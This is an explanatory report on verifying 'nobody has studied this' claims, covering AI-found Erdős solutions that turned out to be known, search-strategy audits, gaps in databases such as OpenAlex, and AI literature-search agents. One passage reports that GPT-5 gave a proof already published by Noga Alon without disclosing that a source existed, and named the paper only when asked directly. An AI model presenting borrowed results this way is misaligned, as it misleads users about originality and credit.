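On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted an AI-generated proof for problem 333. He wrote that "to the best of our knowledge, this is the first case" of a language model fully autonomously solving an Erdős problem that no human had solved. Within hours, another user pointed to the 1977 paper, which Erdős himself co-wrote. Barreto asked everyone on the site to put more effort into searching the literature and said he had now "fallen for this twice", as Quanta Magazine reported. The Google team had known about the 1977 paper since Aletheia's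 run earlier that month but was holding back its results until it finished checking them.

Checking whether solutions were already in the literature took Feng and colleagues longer than anything else in the project, and they found it harder than checking whether the solutions were correct. At one stage they counted nine new solutions by Aletheia, but the number fell to four as they sorted out the literature. None of the reductions came from an error in the mathematics. More than half of the provisional claims to be first therefore failed, although specialists had looked at them. The team describes its classification as at best an upper bound on novelty, and thinks it plausible that people found the remaining solutions years ago and never published them.

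Nine claims are a tiny sample, and probably an unfavourable one. Feng and colleagues say that, in their experience, mathematicians working without AI very rarely publish something already known. They suspect that the AI solutions are so often redundant because they are too simple to have attracted attention had a human found them. This is plausible, and a mathematician who has spent two years on a problem has usually read most of the related work, unlike an AI system running through 700 problems in a week. But people searched for precedents to these solutions more intensively than anyone does for ordinary papers, which may explain some of the difference.

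Experts can also miss existing work in their own field. Bubeck and colleagues report an account from Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, who asked GPT-5 about a problem on error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. After several false starts, GPT-5 proved half of the answer, and they found the other half themselves. They then learned that Noga Alon had posted the full answer nearly three years earlier, with the same proof GPT-5 had given them. When somebody later asked GPT-5 Pro directly whether it knew anything about the question, it named Alon's paper. Guruswami and Gopalan had first asked for a solution, and GPT-5 gave one without mentioning that it had a source.

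### Publishing the searches that found nothing

Since the GPT-5 search, Bloom, Tao and others have begun to report on the website when a language model has searched the literature for a solution to a problem and found none. Bubeck and colleagues call such a report a "soft certificate" that no published solution is likely to exist. This improves on the bare label because readers can see that a search took place and which tool ran it.

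The certificate is weaker evidence than it might seem, though. Sawhney and Sellke had put every open problem to GPT-5, but Problem 333 is on neither of their lists of finds, even though the answer was in a paper by Erdős himself. The Google study then found nearly as many solved problems as the first search had. A few of those may have been added to the list between the two searches, and one answer dates only from November, but if the first search had caught almost everything, the second would have found far fewer. If the models tend to miss the same papers, several certificates for the same problem would add less evidence than their number suggests.

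### What medical citations can and can't show

Related evidence from medicine measures how often trial reports cite earlier trials, not how often they wrongly claim that none exist. In *A Systematic Examination of the Citation of Prior Research in Reports of Randomized, Controlled Trials* (2011), Karen Robinson and Steven Goodman examined 1,523 trials from 227 meta-analyses, which are studies that pool the results of trials on one question. For each trial, they calculated what share of the earlier trials in the same meta-analysis its report cited. The median was 21 per cent. Reports typically cited two earlier trials, however many there were.

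The authors may have known about trials in the other 79 per cent and left them out because the journal limited references, because they thought little of them, or because the results were inconvenient. They may also have considered their question different from the one the meta-analysts later grouped it under. And an author can cite a trial without having searched, by copying the citation from another paper. So the figure doesn't measure how often searches miss trials, and since few of these authors claimed that no earlier trial existed, it doesn't measure how often such claims are wrong either.

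If authors mention about one earlier trial in five, the chance that a trial report would mention an existing earlier trial, *s*, is roughly 0.2. An assistant that puts the chance of an earlier trial existing at 50 per cent before reading the report should lower it only to 44 per cent if the report doesn't mention one. An introduction that cites no predecessors is very weak evidence that there are none, so a claim in it that "this is the first trial" is worth checking with a separate search.

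To measure how often "first study" claims are true, researchers would have to draw a random sample of them and repeat each search, preferably with better tools than the original authors had. Counting the claims already found to be false would not give the error rate, because nobody knows how many claims went unchecked.

### Why the known error rates are too low

The same difficulty affects the Erdős figures. A false claim that nothing exists is discovered only if somebody searches again and finds what the first search missed. If *e* is the share of claims that are false and *d* is the chance that a false claim is discovered, then the share of claims discovered to be false is *e* × *d*, which is smaller than *e* unless every false claim is discovered.

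Together, the two efforts found 19 false labels out of roughly 700, or just under 3 per cent. If they caught half of the false labels, the true rate was about 5 per cent. If they caught a fifth, it was about 14 per cent. Neither paper shows which estimate is closer, and a later section covers methods that could. The answers most likely to remain unfound are those like Rogers's theorem, which a second search would miss for the same reason as the first.

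This lower bound applies only to the list it came from. Many Erdős problems are obscure, and some labels rest on one person's quick search, so a specialist who has spent months reading about a question should be wrong less often. But outside mathematics, people find it harder to agree on whether an earlier study answered the same question, and critics can more easily dispute a claim to be first. For an assistant, the 3 per cent is most useful as a warning about *p*. Some of these questions had answers even after at least one mathematician had looked and found nothing, and the easy ones had them surprisingly often.

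## How to define the question and search for a study that would refute the claim

Many of the Erdős solutions went unnoticed because people had searched for them using the wording of the problems. A single qualifying study refutes a claim that no studies exist, so the best search is one designed to find such a study. The searcher first has to decide which studies would qualify.

### What would count as a study of the question

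Medical reviewers usually split a question into a population, an intervention, a comparison, an outcome and often a study design. In the standing-desk question the population is air traffic controllers, the intervention is a standing desk, the comparison is an ordinary desk, the outcome is errors, and the design is a randomised trial.

The searcher must still decide whether trainees in a simulator count as controllers, whether a height-adjustable desk counts as a standing desk, and whether to include a trial that measured reaction times or one that appeared only as a conference abstract. The answers depend on what the user needs. An aviation authority deciding whether to buy desks would want to know about a simulator trial, while someone planning a trial in a working control tower might treat it as only a near match. The searcher should write the answers down before seeing any results, because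 afterwards it is too easy to rule out an inconvenient study over a detail that nobody had thought important.

These decisions can exclude many studies. *Generative artificial intelligence use in evidence synthesis* (Clark, Barton and colleagues, 2025) reviewed tests of AI on systematic review tasks and accepted only peer-reviewed publications. It excluded 112 of the 131 reports read in full, including 35 for being the wrong type of publication. That rule is defensible for a review of accuracy, but if the other 19 reports had not existed, the reviewers could have truthfully said they found no peer-reviewed study and might well have been wrong to say that nobody had studied the question.

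Each condition added to a question makes "none exist" more likely to be true and less worth knowing. If nobody has tried standing desks in any workers, nobody has tried them in air traffic controllers, but the reverse does not follow. Suppose there are 40 trials of standing desks, and each further condition holds for one trial in five, independently of the others. The chance that no trial qualifies is about 0.01 per cent with one further condition, 20 per cent with two, 73 per cent with three and 94 per cent with four. A researcher who wants to be first can therefore add conditions until the claim is very likely true, even if nobody has searched, for example by claiming that nobody has run a trial in night-shift tower controllers over 50 with back pain.

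An assistant can reasonably drop a condition from the question if a study that doesn't meet it would still answer what the user asked. It also helps to report the broadest claim the search supports. "I found no trial in any control-room job" is more informative than "I found no trial in air traffic controllers", though it takes more searching to justify.

### Building the search

For each part of the question, the searcher lists the words that an author might have used and joins them with OR. AND then joins the parts, so that a record must match at least one term from each. For a medical database, a first attempt might look like this:

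```
(air traffic control* OR ATCO* OR tower controller*
   OR Aviation [subject heading])
AND
(standing desk* OR sit-stand OR height-adjustable
   OR standing workstation* OR Posture [subject heading])
```

The asterisk stands for any ending, so "control*" matches "control", "controller" and "controllers". *Subject headings* are standard labels that indexers or software attach to a record according to its content, whatever words its authors used. PubMed's are called Medical Subject Headings, or MeSH, and form a hierarchy. A searcher can "explode" a heading to include the narrower ones beneath it, so that *Posture* also finds records labelled *Standing Position*. *Translating systematic searches in the APA PsycInfo database from Ovid to EBSCOhost*, a tutorial for expert searchers, repeats the Cochrane Handbook's advice to use both headings and ordinary words. Headings help find papers with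 unusual wording but can miss papers that indexers labelled badly or have not yet labelled, which a search for ordinary words can find.

The example leaves out the comparison, the outcome and the design. *Searching for studies*, a guide for Campbell systematic reviews, likewise builds a search from the population and the intervention. Each extra part joined with AND may exclude the study you are looking for. If the terms for each part match 85 per cent of relevant records, and misses are independent, a search on two parts finds 72 per cent and a search on all five finds 44 per cent. The searcher can check the other three parts when reading the results.

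### How one missing term produces a false "none"

Suppose the trial exists under the title "Sit-stand consoles and loss of separation in en route control". ("Loss of separation" means aircraft coming closer together than the rules allow.) A search for "standing desk" AND "air traffic controller" might well return nothing. Adding twenty more terms for controllers would not help if the other half of the search still lacked "sit-stand", because a record has to match both halves.

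Published searches contain errors of this kind. Salvador-Oliván, Marco-Cuenca and Arquero-Avilés (2019), in *Errors in search strategies used in systematic reviews and their effects*, corrected parts of published PubMed searches and ran both versions. One review had searched for the heart condition atrial fibrillation by its subject heading alone, which returned 46,134 records. Adding the same phrase as ordinary words, together with the synonym "auricular fibrillation", returned 68,419, so the original search had missed about a third of them.

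Two of the published pieces returned no records. In one, the reviewers had looked for Schwann cells (which support nerves) of the olfactory nerve by searching for two exact phrases, one of which was "olfactory schwann cell". Searching for the cells and the nerve as separate terms joined with AND returned 307 records. In the other, the reviewers had tagged everyday words such as "prognostic" as subject headings, although the heading is "prognosis". The corrected version returned 1,191 records. Perhaps few of these records were relevant, and some of the corrections also broadened the search in other ways. Even so, anyone who relied on either empty result would have reported a gap in the literature when the fault was in the query.

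Before accepting an empty result, an assistant can run each part of the search alone. If the standing-desk terms return nothing even without the controller terms, the query is probably broken.

### Widening the search

The searcher then drops one part of the question at a time. Without the population, the search returns standing-desk studies in every occupation. One of them may have included controllers among other shift workers and mentioned them only in a table. Without the intervention, the search returns studies of controllers, one of which may have tested standing as part of a larger redesign of the workstation. The second list could be very long, so the searcher may need to narrow it with terms for errors or randomised trials.

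In the earlier example, a two-part search missed 28 per cent of relevant records because it lost a record whenever either part failed. If the searcher also runs each part alone, the search misses a record only when both parts fail, about 2 per cent of the time. This requires a great deal of reading, which used to be a good reason not to do it but is less of one for an AI assistant that can read a thousand abstracts.

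Dropping parts also finds the nearest papers, such as the two trials in call-centre staff, and the searcher can follow citations from these. Backward searching means reading their reference lists, and forward searching means looking for later papers that cite them. Both can find a study whose wording no one would have guessed. Medical trial reports typically don't cite most of the earlier trials, so starting from several papers helps. Even then, citation searching may add no studies. Clark and colleagues got 547 records from it, read 17 in full and included none.

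Finally, the searcher should try the vocabulary of other fields. A public-health researcher might have filed the standing-desk trial under "sedentary behaviour", an ergonomist under "workstation design" and an aviation psychologist under "controller working position". *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from drug development, where laboratory papers may describe a mechanism in biochemical terms and trial reports may describe it through its clinical effects. Software that compares texts could treat these as separate subjects. The paper also notes that terms change over time and that one term can mean different things in different fields. The near matches are a good source of new terms because they already describe most of the question.

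### How librarians check a search, and how often they find errors

*PRESS* (Sampson, McGowan and colleagues, 2008) describes how librarians can catch mistakes in an electronic search strategy before running it, through a peer review in which a second expert checks the draft against a checklist. According to *What editors, reviewers, researchers and librarians need to know*, the reviewer first asks whether the searcher has translated the research question into the right concepts, then looks for misplaced ANDs and ORs. The reviewer also questions any use of NOT, because it can remove relevant papers by accident. For instance, excluding "pilots" from the standing-desk search would lose any trial that enrolled both pilots and controllers, as well as any "pilot study".

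PRISMA-S is a checklist for reporting a finished search. Its items include the name of each database, the full search exactly as run, any limits, the date and the number of records found. Cochrane's checklist for the editors of its reviews on work and health includes both PRISMA-S and PRESS. They serve different purposes, since a bad search can be reported in full. PRISMA-S matters for a report that no studies exist because it lets readers find any synonyms the search left out.

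Search errors are common, even in reviews by experienced teams. Two librarians scored 63 searches from Cochrane reviews for *Errors in search strategies were identified by type and frequency* (Sampson and McGowan, 2006). Of these searches, 90.5 per cent had at least one error, and 82.5 per cent had an error that could lower recall. Salvador-Oliván and colleagues found similar rates in 137 reviews from January 2018.

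| | Sampson and McGowan | Salvador-Oliván and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Searches assessed | 63 | 137 |
| With any error | 90.5% | 92.7% |
| With an error that could lower recall | 82.5% | 78.1% |
| Missing subject headings | 44.4% | 21.9% |
| Missing synonyms | not assessed | 54.0% |
| Wrong use of AND or OR | 19.0% | 1.5% |

Neither audit measured how many studies the reviews missed, so these figures do not mean that four reviews in five overlooked one. A second database or a reference list may have supplied what a faulty search missed, and a search can omit a synonym that no relevant paper used. But both audits could assess only properly reported searches. Salvador-Oliván and colleagues had to discard 216 of the 353 reviews that had used PubMed, mostly because they gave only a list of terms or concepts. The searches in those reviews were probably no better than the ones that could be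 assessed.

Reporting had not improved much by 2021. Rethlefsen, Brigham and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic review search strategies are poorly reported and not reproducible*, tried to repeat the 453 database searches in 100 reviews. Only 22 searches (4.9 per cent) reported all six of the PRISMA-S items they checked. They could reproduce 47 searches (10.4 per cent) to within 10 per cent of the original number of results, and only one review had searches that were all reproducible. The share is low partly because information was missing, so they could compare the old and new counts for only 88 searches. Even among those, the counts differed by more than 10 per cent for nearly half the searches, and by more than 1,000 per cent for six.

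Involving a librarian probably helps, though the evidence is fairly weak. Schellinger, Sewell and colleagues (2021), in *The effect of librarian involvement on the quality of systematic reviews*, examined 913 dental reviews. The search was reproducible in 69.6 per cent of those with a librarian among the authors and 48.8 per cent of those that mentioned no librarian. Only 23 reviews were in the first group, and the difference was not statistically significant. *Improving peer review of systematic reviews* (2025) describes a randomised trial at three medical journals, which invited a librarian to referee half of 400 manuscripts. This made no significant difference to how well the revised papers reported their searches or to the risk of bias in them, although the journals rejected more of the manuscripts in the librarian group. These searches had been finished long before the manuscripts reached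 the journals, so the trial provides little evidence about PRESS, which catches errors while they are still easy to correct. An AI assistant could have a second model review each query before running it, which would take very little extra compute.

### Searches that language models write or run

Clark and colleagues found three studies that compared searches by generative AI with searches by people. The AI tools missed between 68 and 96 per cent of the relevant studies, with a median of 91 per cent. If a tool has a 9 per cent chance of finding a study, an empty search is hardly worth reporting, because it lowers the probability that one exists only from 30 per cent to 28 per cent.

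The largest of the three studies covered 112 searches and gave ChatGPT five differently worded prompts. The worst prompt found 8 per cent of the relevant studies and the best found 32 per cent. The AI tools were much faster than people. In another of the three studies, searching took people 644 minutes, Perplexity 57 minutes and ChatGPT 5 minutes.

There are two reasons to treat the 91 per cent with caution. The studies that people had found were the answer key, so the human searches scored zero misses by definition, and a tool got no credit for finding a relevant study that people had overlooked. The tools also all date from before 2025, and GPT-5.6-Sol's 65 per cent recall on computer-science questions suggests that newer search agents do much better.

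In *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues (2026) examined 229 studies of language models on review tasks, most of which were not about searching. In 99.8 per cent of the 440 tasks, the researchers did not report setting aside the test data before they tuned their prompts. Tuning a prompt on the test data makes a model look better than it is. This is a reason to doubt any very high figure, but it can't explain the low recall that Clark and colleagues found.

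Lau and Golder (2025) compared Elicit, an AI tool that finds papers and helps with systematic reviews, with the conventional searches in four reviews. Weidener and colleagues cite the result as 39.5 per cent sensitivity for the AI search and 94.5 per cent for the conventional ones, and attribute the difference to Elicit's restriction to open-access papers, which no query can overcome. If there is a 30 per cent chance beforehand that a single study exists, an empty result lowers that to 21 per cent at Elicit's sensitivity and 2 per cent at that of the conventional searches. UBC Wiki's *Artificial intelligence (AI) Search Tools Used in Literature Reviews and Comprehensive Searching*, a librarian's annotated list of such studies, notes that Elicit also had high precision and found some studies that the conventional searches had missed. The list also cites Bernard and colleagues (2025), who compared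 Elicit with a published review and similarly found it useful as a complement to ordinary searching. Elicit is therefore a good place to start a search, but an empty result from it is a poor basis for reporting that no studies exist.

Models make some of the same mistakes that audits have found in human searches. UBC Wiki repeats a warning that ChatGPT's PubMed queries can include subject headings that do not exist, the error that caused one of the false zeros above. It also describes a study in which two librarians, Bourgeois and Ellingson (2025), compared ChatGPT's search strategies with a published one and found poor recall and poor reproducibility. Canada's Drug Agency tested three other tools, including Microsoft Copilot, on seven completed projects and found that their performance varied by task.

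Poor reproducibility matters less if the model only writes the query. The model may write a different query next time, but anyone can paste the first one into PubMed and check the result. When a tool interprets the question, searches and ranks the papers internally, the user may be able to rerun only the original question. An assistant that reports that no studies exist should therefore keep the exact queries, the dates and the number of results, as PRISMA-S requires human reviewers to do. Going by the figures from Rethlefsen and colleagues, an assistant that did this every time would report its searches better than most published reviews.

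### Agents that try to prove the idea is old

An assistant told to "find related work" can finish the task by returning related papers that don't answer the question. Some developers now tell their agents to try to refute a claim instead. *pAI/MSc* (Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio, 2026) describes a system of 23 specialised agents that turns a researcher's hypothesis into a draft paper, mainly in machine-learning theory. Its literature agent must "try to kill the novelty claim" by assuming that the central claim is already known and looking for the proof.

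The agent gives each claim one of four statuses: OPEN, PARTIAL, KNOWN or EQUIVALENT_KNOWN. The last is apparently for a result that already exists in another form, as with the Erdős problem whose answer followed from a theorem about a broader class of functions. If the status is KNOWN or EQUIVALENT_KNOWN, the system must either change the proposed contribution or show that the earlier result does not cover it. This design seems sensible because it directs effort at the one kind of evidence that could settle whether the contribution is new. But Abdelmoneum and colleagues postpone a proper evaluation. They warn that the finished work may still duplicate prior art the system did not detect, and they leave the final judgement of novelty to people.

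Weidener and colleagues built a novelty agent for biomedical research. It splits the question into an intervention, a target, a measured outcome and an organism, and a language model generates synonyms for each. The agent then pairs each synonym for the intervention with each synonym for the target, so six of one and five of the other would give 30 queries, and runs them in every available database. In a database that accepts OR and AND, a single query could cover all the pairs, but many modern search tools take only a short phrase. The agent also searches a store of papers by meaning, to find wording that the synonyms miss. Finally, it classifies the idea as identical to earlier work, narrower, broader, a near miss or novel. The developers benchmarked only their data-analysis agent, so the accuracy of these classifications is unknown.

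Both designs should reduce false reports that nothing exists, but they also make the agent more likely to accept a loosely related paper as prior work. Weidener and colleagues' agent initially labels a paper an "exact match" if its title or abstract contains terms for both the intervention and the target. A survey asking air traffic controllers whether they would like standing desks would meet that criterion. Later steps look for sentences in the full text that contain both terms, which the survey would have many of, and may ask a language model for a verdict.

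The more papers the agent considers, the more likely it is to wrongly accept one as prior work. If it examines 200 candidates and has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly accepting each, it has an 87 per cent chance of wrongly accepting at least one, assuming that the errors are independent. Even if the chance for each paper is 0.1 per cent, the overall chance is 18 per cent. An agent that searches widely and judges leniently would find supposed prior work for almost any question.

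The screening results that Clark and colleagues collected suggest that both kinds of error are common. Across the studies, AI tools wrongly included a median of 10 per cent of irrelevant records and wrongly excluded a median of 28 per cent of relevant ones. These models are also older, and screeners often include doubtful records for someone to read in full. But if a model wrongly excludes the one study that matters, an assistant can report that no study exists even though its search retrieved one.

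The definition written at the start protects against both errors. For each serious candidate, the agent can be required to quote the passages that give the population, the intervention, the comparison, the outcome and the design. If it can't find one of these in the full text, the paper is at best a near match, and the agent should describe it that way to the user. In the survey of controllers, the agent would find no comparison with ordinary desks, no count of errors and no random assignment.

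A false "already done" is easier to correct than a false "none exist", provided that somebody reads the paper. A user who receives the survey with a link will see within a minute that it isn't a trial. But if an automated system drops or rewrites an idea as soon as an agent marks it KNOWN, nobody may ever open the survey, and the trial will still not be run.

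## What databases and search tools cannot show

Even a good query can't find a trial that is unpublished or missing from the index. Researchers have measured these gaps mainly in medicine, where ethics committees' lists of approved trials provide a baseline count.

### Trials that nobody publishes

*Inadequate Dissemination of Phase I Trials* (Decullier, Chan and Chapuis, 2009) tracks drug trials that 25 French ethics committees approved in 1994. It compares 140 phase I trials, which are small early tests of a drug's safety, with 304 later-phase trials. Investigators completed 127 of the phase I trials but published only 21 of those (17 per cent) as journal articles. They completed 218 of the later-phase trials and published 93 of those (43 per cent).

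Some of the others appeared as *grey literature*, meaning documents such as internal reports, theses and posters that most libraries don't hold. Among the trials for which investigators gave this information, 57 per cent of the completed phase I trials and 31 per cent of the later ones had produced no written report, even counting grey literature. Decullier and colleagues relied on the investigators' own answers, and a third of the questionnaires got no usable reply. They suspect that the missing trials were less likely to have been published.

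Investigators published 64 per cent of later-phase trials that confirmed their hypothesis, but 21 per cent of those that contradicted it or were inconclusive. A search is therefore most likely to miss trials that found no benefit. It can also miss warnings of harm. In 2006, six healthy volunteers had serious reactions to an experimental antibody, TGN1412. Decullier and colleagues say this might not have happened if the results of an earlier, unpublished trial of a similar antibody had been known.

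Publication has improved since then. *Nonregistration, Discontinuation, and Nonpublication of Randomized Trials* (Speich, Taji Heravi and colleagues, 2025) followed up 347 randomised trials that ethics committees in Switzerland, the UK, Germany and Canada approved in 2016. About eight and a half years later, 249 (72 per cent) had results in journal articles, another 27 had results only in a trial register, and 71 (20.5 per cent) had no public results. Of the trials with industry sponsors, 8 per cent had no public results, compared with 34 per cent of the rest.

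A *trial register* is a public database where investigators are supposed to describe a trial before enrolling the first participant, so the entry doesn't depend on whether the trial later produces a paper or a welcome result. Of the 98 trials without a journal article, 80 were in a register. An assistant that searched only journals could have found at most 72 per cent of the 347 trials. Searching registers as well would have raised that limit to 95 per cent.

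A register entry shows that somebody planned a trial, which may be all the user needs to know, but it doesn't show that the trial finished. Investigators stopped 31 per cent of the trials that Speich and colleagues studied early. Some investigators also register their trials late. *Towards monitoring of global health research* examined 200 registered trials and found that investigators had registered 76 of them more than 60 days after the start. A trial of standing desks might not be in any register, because an ergonomist who counts controllers' errors may not think of the study as a clinical trial.

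A published protocol can also be evidence of a trial whose results were never published. Vorland, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Publication of Results of Registered Trials With Published Study Protocols, 2011-2022*, estimate that about 36 per cent of trials with a published protocol never published their main results. An assistant that excludes protocols because they "aren't studies" misses this evidence.

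### What each index contains

Even after a trial is published in a journal, a search will miss it if the index doesn't include the paper. PubMed covers biomedicine. Scopus and Web of Science cover all fields but require a subscription, while Google Scholar, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex are free. OpenAlex began in 2022 with data from a discontinued Microsoft index.

Databases differ little in their coverage of well-known medical papers. Elicit's help page summarises a 2025 comparison by Rajit and colleagues, who looked for 1,249 papers from international clinical guidelines. OpenAlex had 98.6 per cent of them, Semantic Scholar 98.3 per cent and PubMed 93.0 per cent.

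Walters (2025), in *Comparing Conventional and Alternative Mechanisms of Discovering and Accessing the Scientific Literature*, searched 15 services for 875 known documents, from chemistry to education. Google Scholar had more of them than all of his university's databases combined. Scopus had fewer than Google Scholar or OpenAlex, and many single-subject databases had large gaps even in their own subject. *Mapping large bodies of research in environmental sciences* compared how well indexes covered one large collection of environmental studies. Scopus and OpenAlex had most of the studies, and Web of Science had somewhat fewer.

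| Index | Coverage in these comparisons | Drawbacks when checking that no study exists |
|---|---|---|
| PubMed | 93.0% of guideline papers | Biomedicine only |
| Scopus | Fewer of Walters's documents than Google Scholar or OpenAlex | Under-represents non-English work; often omits preprints and conference papers |
| Web of Science | Somewhat fewer environmental studies than Scopus | The same gaps as Scopus |
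| Google Scholar | More of Walters's documents than all his university's databases combined | No exact result counts, abstract search or bulk export |
| Semantic Scholar | 98.3% of guideline papers | Publishers have had some abstracts withheld |
| OpenAlex | 98.6% of guideline papers | Many records have no abstract; no wildcards |

*A comparison of preprint search aggregators* reports that Google Scholar gives no exact count of results and no way to export them, so nobody can fully document a search there. OpenAlex doesn't support wildcards, so a searcher would have to write out each word ending that the asterisks cover in the earlier standing-desk query.

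High coverage figures are biased because they are based on papers that somebody has already found. *Analyzing the Utility of Openalex to Identify Studies for Systematic Reviews* (Stansfield, Dehdarirad and colleagues, 2025) offers rare evidence about the rest. The team had collected 131 studies of diabetic eye screening from 26 sources, and OpenAlex contained 128 of them (98 per cent). It lacked an article from a nursing journal, a report and a master's thesis. The team also had 34 records that looked relevant but whose full text they could not obtain, and OpenAlex contained only nine of these. Its coverage of the two groups together is 83 per cent. A trial that everyone in the field has overlooked is probably more like the 34 than the 131.

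### Other languages, theses and reports

OpenAlex covers African research better than Scopus or Web of Science, but it has large gaps for China. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond openness*, checked it against a list of 1,987 core Chinese-language journals. OpenAlex included 734 of them (37 per cent), and only 24 per cent of the articles in those 734. Coverage was best for articles from 2000 to 2015 and worse for older and newer ones.

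In aviation and aerospace, OpenAlex had six of the 25 journals and about a third of the articles in those six. If the other 19 journals publish about as many articles each, OpenAlex has roughly 8 per cent of the articles in all 25. The share is probably a little higher, because OpenAlex lists some articles with missing or wrong journal details. Even so, if somebody in China has tested standing desks in control towers and published the trial in one of these journals, OpenAlex very likely doesn't have it.

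Zheng, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex*, trace part of the problem to CNKI, China's largest bibliographic database. From 2003 to 2011, about 60 to 70 per cent of the papers from China that OpenAlex labels as English came from CNKI. By 2016 the share was close to zero. When they checked 100 of these CNKI papers by hand, 99 were in Chinese. A search limited to papers labelled as Chinese would therefore miss nearly all the Chinese papers in OpenAlex. An English query without that limit can find some of them, since Chinese journals often supply English titles and abstracts.

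Research in other languages needs separate checks. *Iranian Scientometrics; Dataset on universities, professors and articles* recommends Google Scholar for Iranian research because it has a much higher proportion of Persian-language journals and local conference papers than Scopus or Web of Science.

Google Scholar also covers theses and books, which Elicit excludes. Databases and search tools all include some reports and miss others. OpenAlex lacked one report in the eye-screening collection but had another, by a First Nations health commission in Quebec, that Stansfield and colleagues' original search of 26 sources had missed.

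### Which indexes AI assistants search

Many AI research assistants draw on the same few indexes. According to its help page, Elicit searches about 138 million papers from Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex and PubMed. Consensus searches more than 400 million papers from the same three sources, according to Anthropic's page on connecting the tool to its Claude assistant. Keenious uses about 188 million of the more than 300 million works in OpenAlex and filters out the rest, according to its page *Understanding Our Data Source*. SMU Libraries, at Singapore Management University, reports that Undermind relies mainly on OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar.

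The number of papers an assistant advertises is a poor measure of its coverage. Elicit's total is a third of Consensus's, although both use the same sources. Elicit removes duplicates and incomplete records before counting, and Consensus may count differently. Because Elicit, Consensus and Undermind share sources, their empty results are not independent.

Elicit had low sensitivity in the study by Lau and Golder. According to its documentation, Elicit includes subscription papers as well as open-access ones, though it normally has only the title and abstract of subscription papers. The missing full text, or the way Elicit ranks results, may explain the low sensitivity better than a restriction to open-access papers, which is the explanation Weidener and colleagues gave.

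Elicit calls its coverage "comprehensive for most systematic reviews" but acknowledges gaps in Chinese publications and grey literature. Shahid Ahmad, who works on growth at the company, was more cautious in an email to users, recommending Elicit as a supplement to ordinary database searches. His description fits Lau and Golder's results better.

### Records without an abstract or full text

An index can include a paper but hold very little text for a search to match. Borrego and Urbano (2025) counted 271.3 million works in OpenAlex in November 2025, and 40 per cent had no abstract. Some of these are library guides and other items that don't normally have abstracts. But *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge* (2025) covered only English-language journal papers from 2021 to 2025, and 41 per cent of those papers, which numbered about 6.7 million, had no abstract in OpenAlex.

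Abstracts seem to be much more widely available in biomedicine. *Invisible to humans, visible to machines* (2026) requested the abstracts of 4,000 biomedical papers and got 99 per cent from PubMed, 99 per cent from OpenAlex and 98 per cent from Semantic Scholar. Crossref, where publishers register their papers, supplied only 75 per cent, and none for the 360 Elsevier papers.

Publishers can also have abstracts removed. OpenAlex took down abstracts of closed-access articles at the request of Springer Nature in November 2022 and Elsevier in November 2024. That same month, librarian Aaron Tay noticed that Elicit and Undermind had begun telling users they couldn't display some abstracts because the content owner had asked them not to (reply to Kramer, 2024, *Blogpost comparing abstract coverage in Crossref and OpenAlex*).

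Stansfield and colleagues happened to search OpenAlex both before and after Elsevier's request. In July 2024 they found 126 of the 128 eye-screening studies in OpenAlex. In March 2025 the same search found 123. The three papers it missed this time were still in OpenAlex, but their abstracts were gone. Following citations from the other papers recovered all three, so citation searching is worth doing even when the query seems sound.

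Software that searches by meaning may entirely miss papers that have no English abstract. *Tracing the Flow of Knowledge From Science to Technology Using Deep Learning* (2025) describes a tool that compares documents through their abstracts. The tool had to leave out 45.5 per cent of OpenAlex works because they had no English abstract when its developers checked.

An abstract also leaves out most of what a paper reports. If a trial in shift workers mentions air traffic controllers only in a table, searching titles and abstracts for controllers will miss it. Google Scholar can find some of these trials because it indexes full text. Most AI assistants have full text mainly for open-access papers, so they can miss a table in a subscription journal article even when the article is in their index.

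Filters depend on the record in the same way. The two eye-screening studies that Stansfield and colleagues missed in July 2024 named no country in their titles or abstracts, and OpenAlex had no country for their authors, so a search limited to five countries excluded them. This could happen often with newer papers. Jahn (2025) reported in *Decrease in affiliation metadata* that only about 6 per cent of Elsevier's 2025 articles in OpenAlex listed their authors' institutions.

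### Why a ranked search never comes back empty

A traditional keyword search can return zero records, so the searcher knows when nothing matched. Many AI tools use *semantic search* instead. A model converts the question and each paper into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors. The tool scores each paper's similarity to the question and returns the top *k*, perhaps 20. Unless the designers add a minimum score, it returns 20 papers for any question, even one that no study has addressed, because some 20 papers always have the highest scores.

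For the standing-desk question, the 20 results might include the call-centre trials, several studies of controllers' fatigue and a review of office furniture. The user would see the same list if nobody had run the trial, if somebody had but the index didn't include it, or if it ranked 21st.

A minimum score doesn't fully solve this. Suppose a call-centre trial called "Standing desks and errors in telephone operators" scores 0.78, and the trial in air traffic controllers, called "Sit-stand consoles and loss of separation", scores 0.74. A cut-off of 0.75 would keep the call-centre trial, which studied the wrong population, and drop the one that answers the question. A cut-off of 0.70 would keep both, along with many irrelevant papers.

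OpenAlex's "related items" function can return many records without finding the relevant ones. For one eye-screening preprint it listed ten related works, and judging by their titles, none had anything to do with diabetes or eyes. When Stansfield and colleagues used the function on 117 relevant studies, it returned 576 records, but none of the 14 studies they were still missing. They also cite a study by Hval and colleagues, who started from known papers and followed OpenAlex's links between records. OpenAlex contained 97 per cent of the 860 studies they were looking for, but they found only 19 per cent. The gap may be smaller now, because OpenAlex's search functions were less developed then, but good coverage doesn't guarantee that a search will find a paper.

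A keyword search that returns thousands of records creates a similar problem if nobody reads them all. In July 2024 Stansfield and colleagues' query returned 21,747 records, of which only 126, about one in 170, belonged to their collection. An agent that stopped after reading the first 100 would have learned little about the rest. Readers therefore need to know how many records matched and how many the assistant examined. Designers can make a search tool signal a probable miss, but until they do, the assistant has to judge from the papers themselves whether any answers the question.

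*AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) gives the agents it compares a common set of search tools. If each agent used its own index, nobody could tell whether the winner searched better or had access to better sources. A user with an empty result faces the same ambiguity, which a known-item test can help to resolve.

### Paywalls and recent studies

A search may return a paper that the assistant cannot open. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* reports that 77 per cent of the journal articles from 1,091 trials were open access, so an assistant without subscriptions could not have read the other 23 per cent in full.

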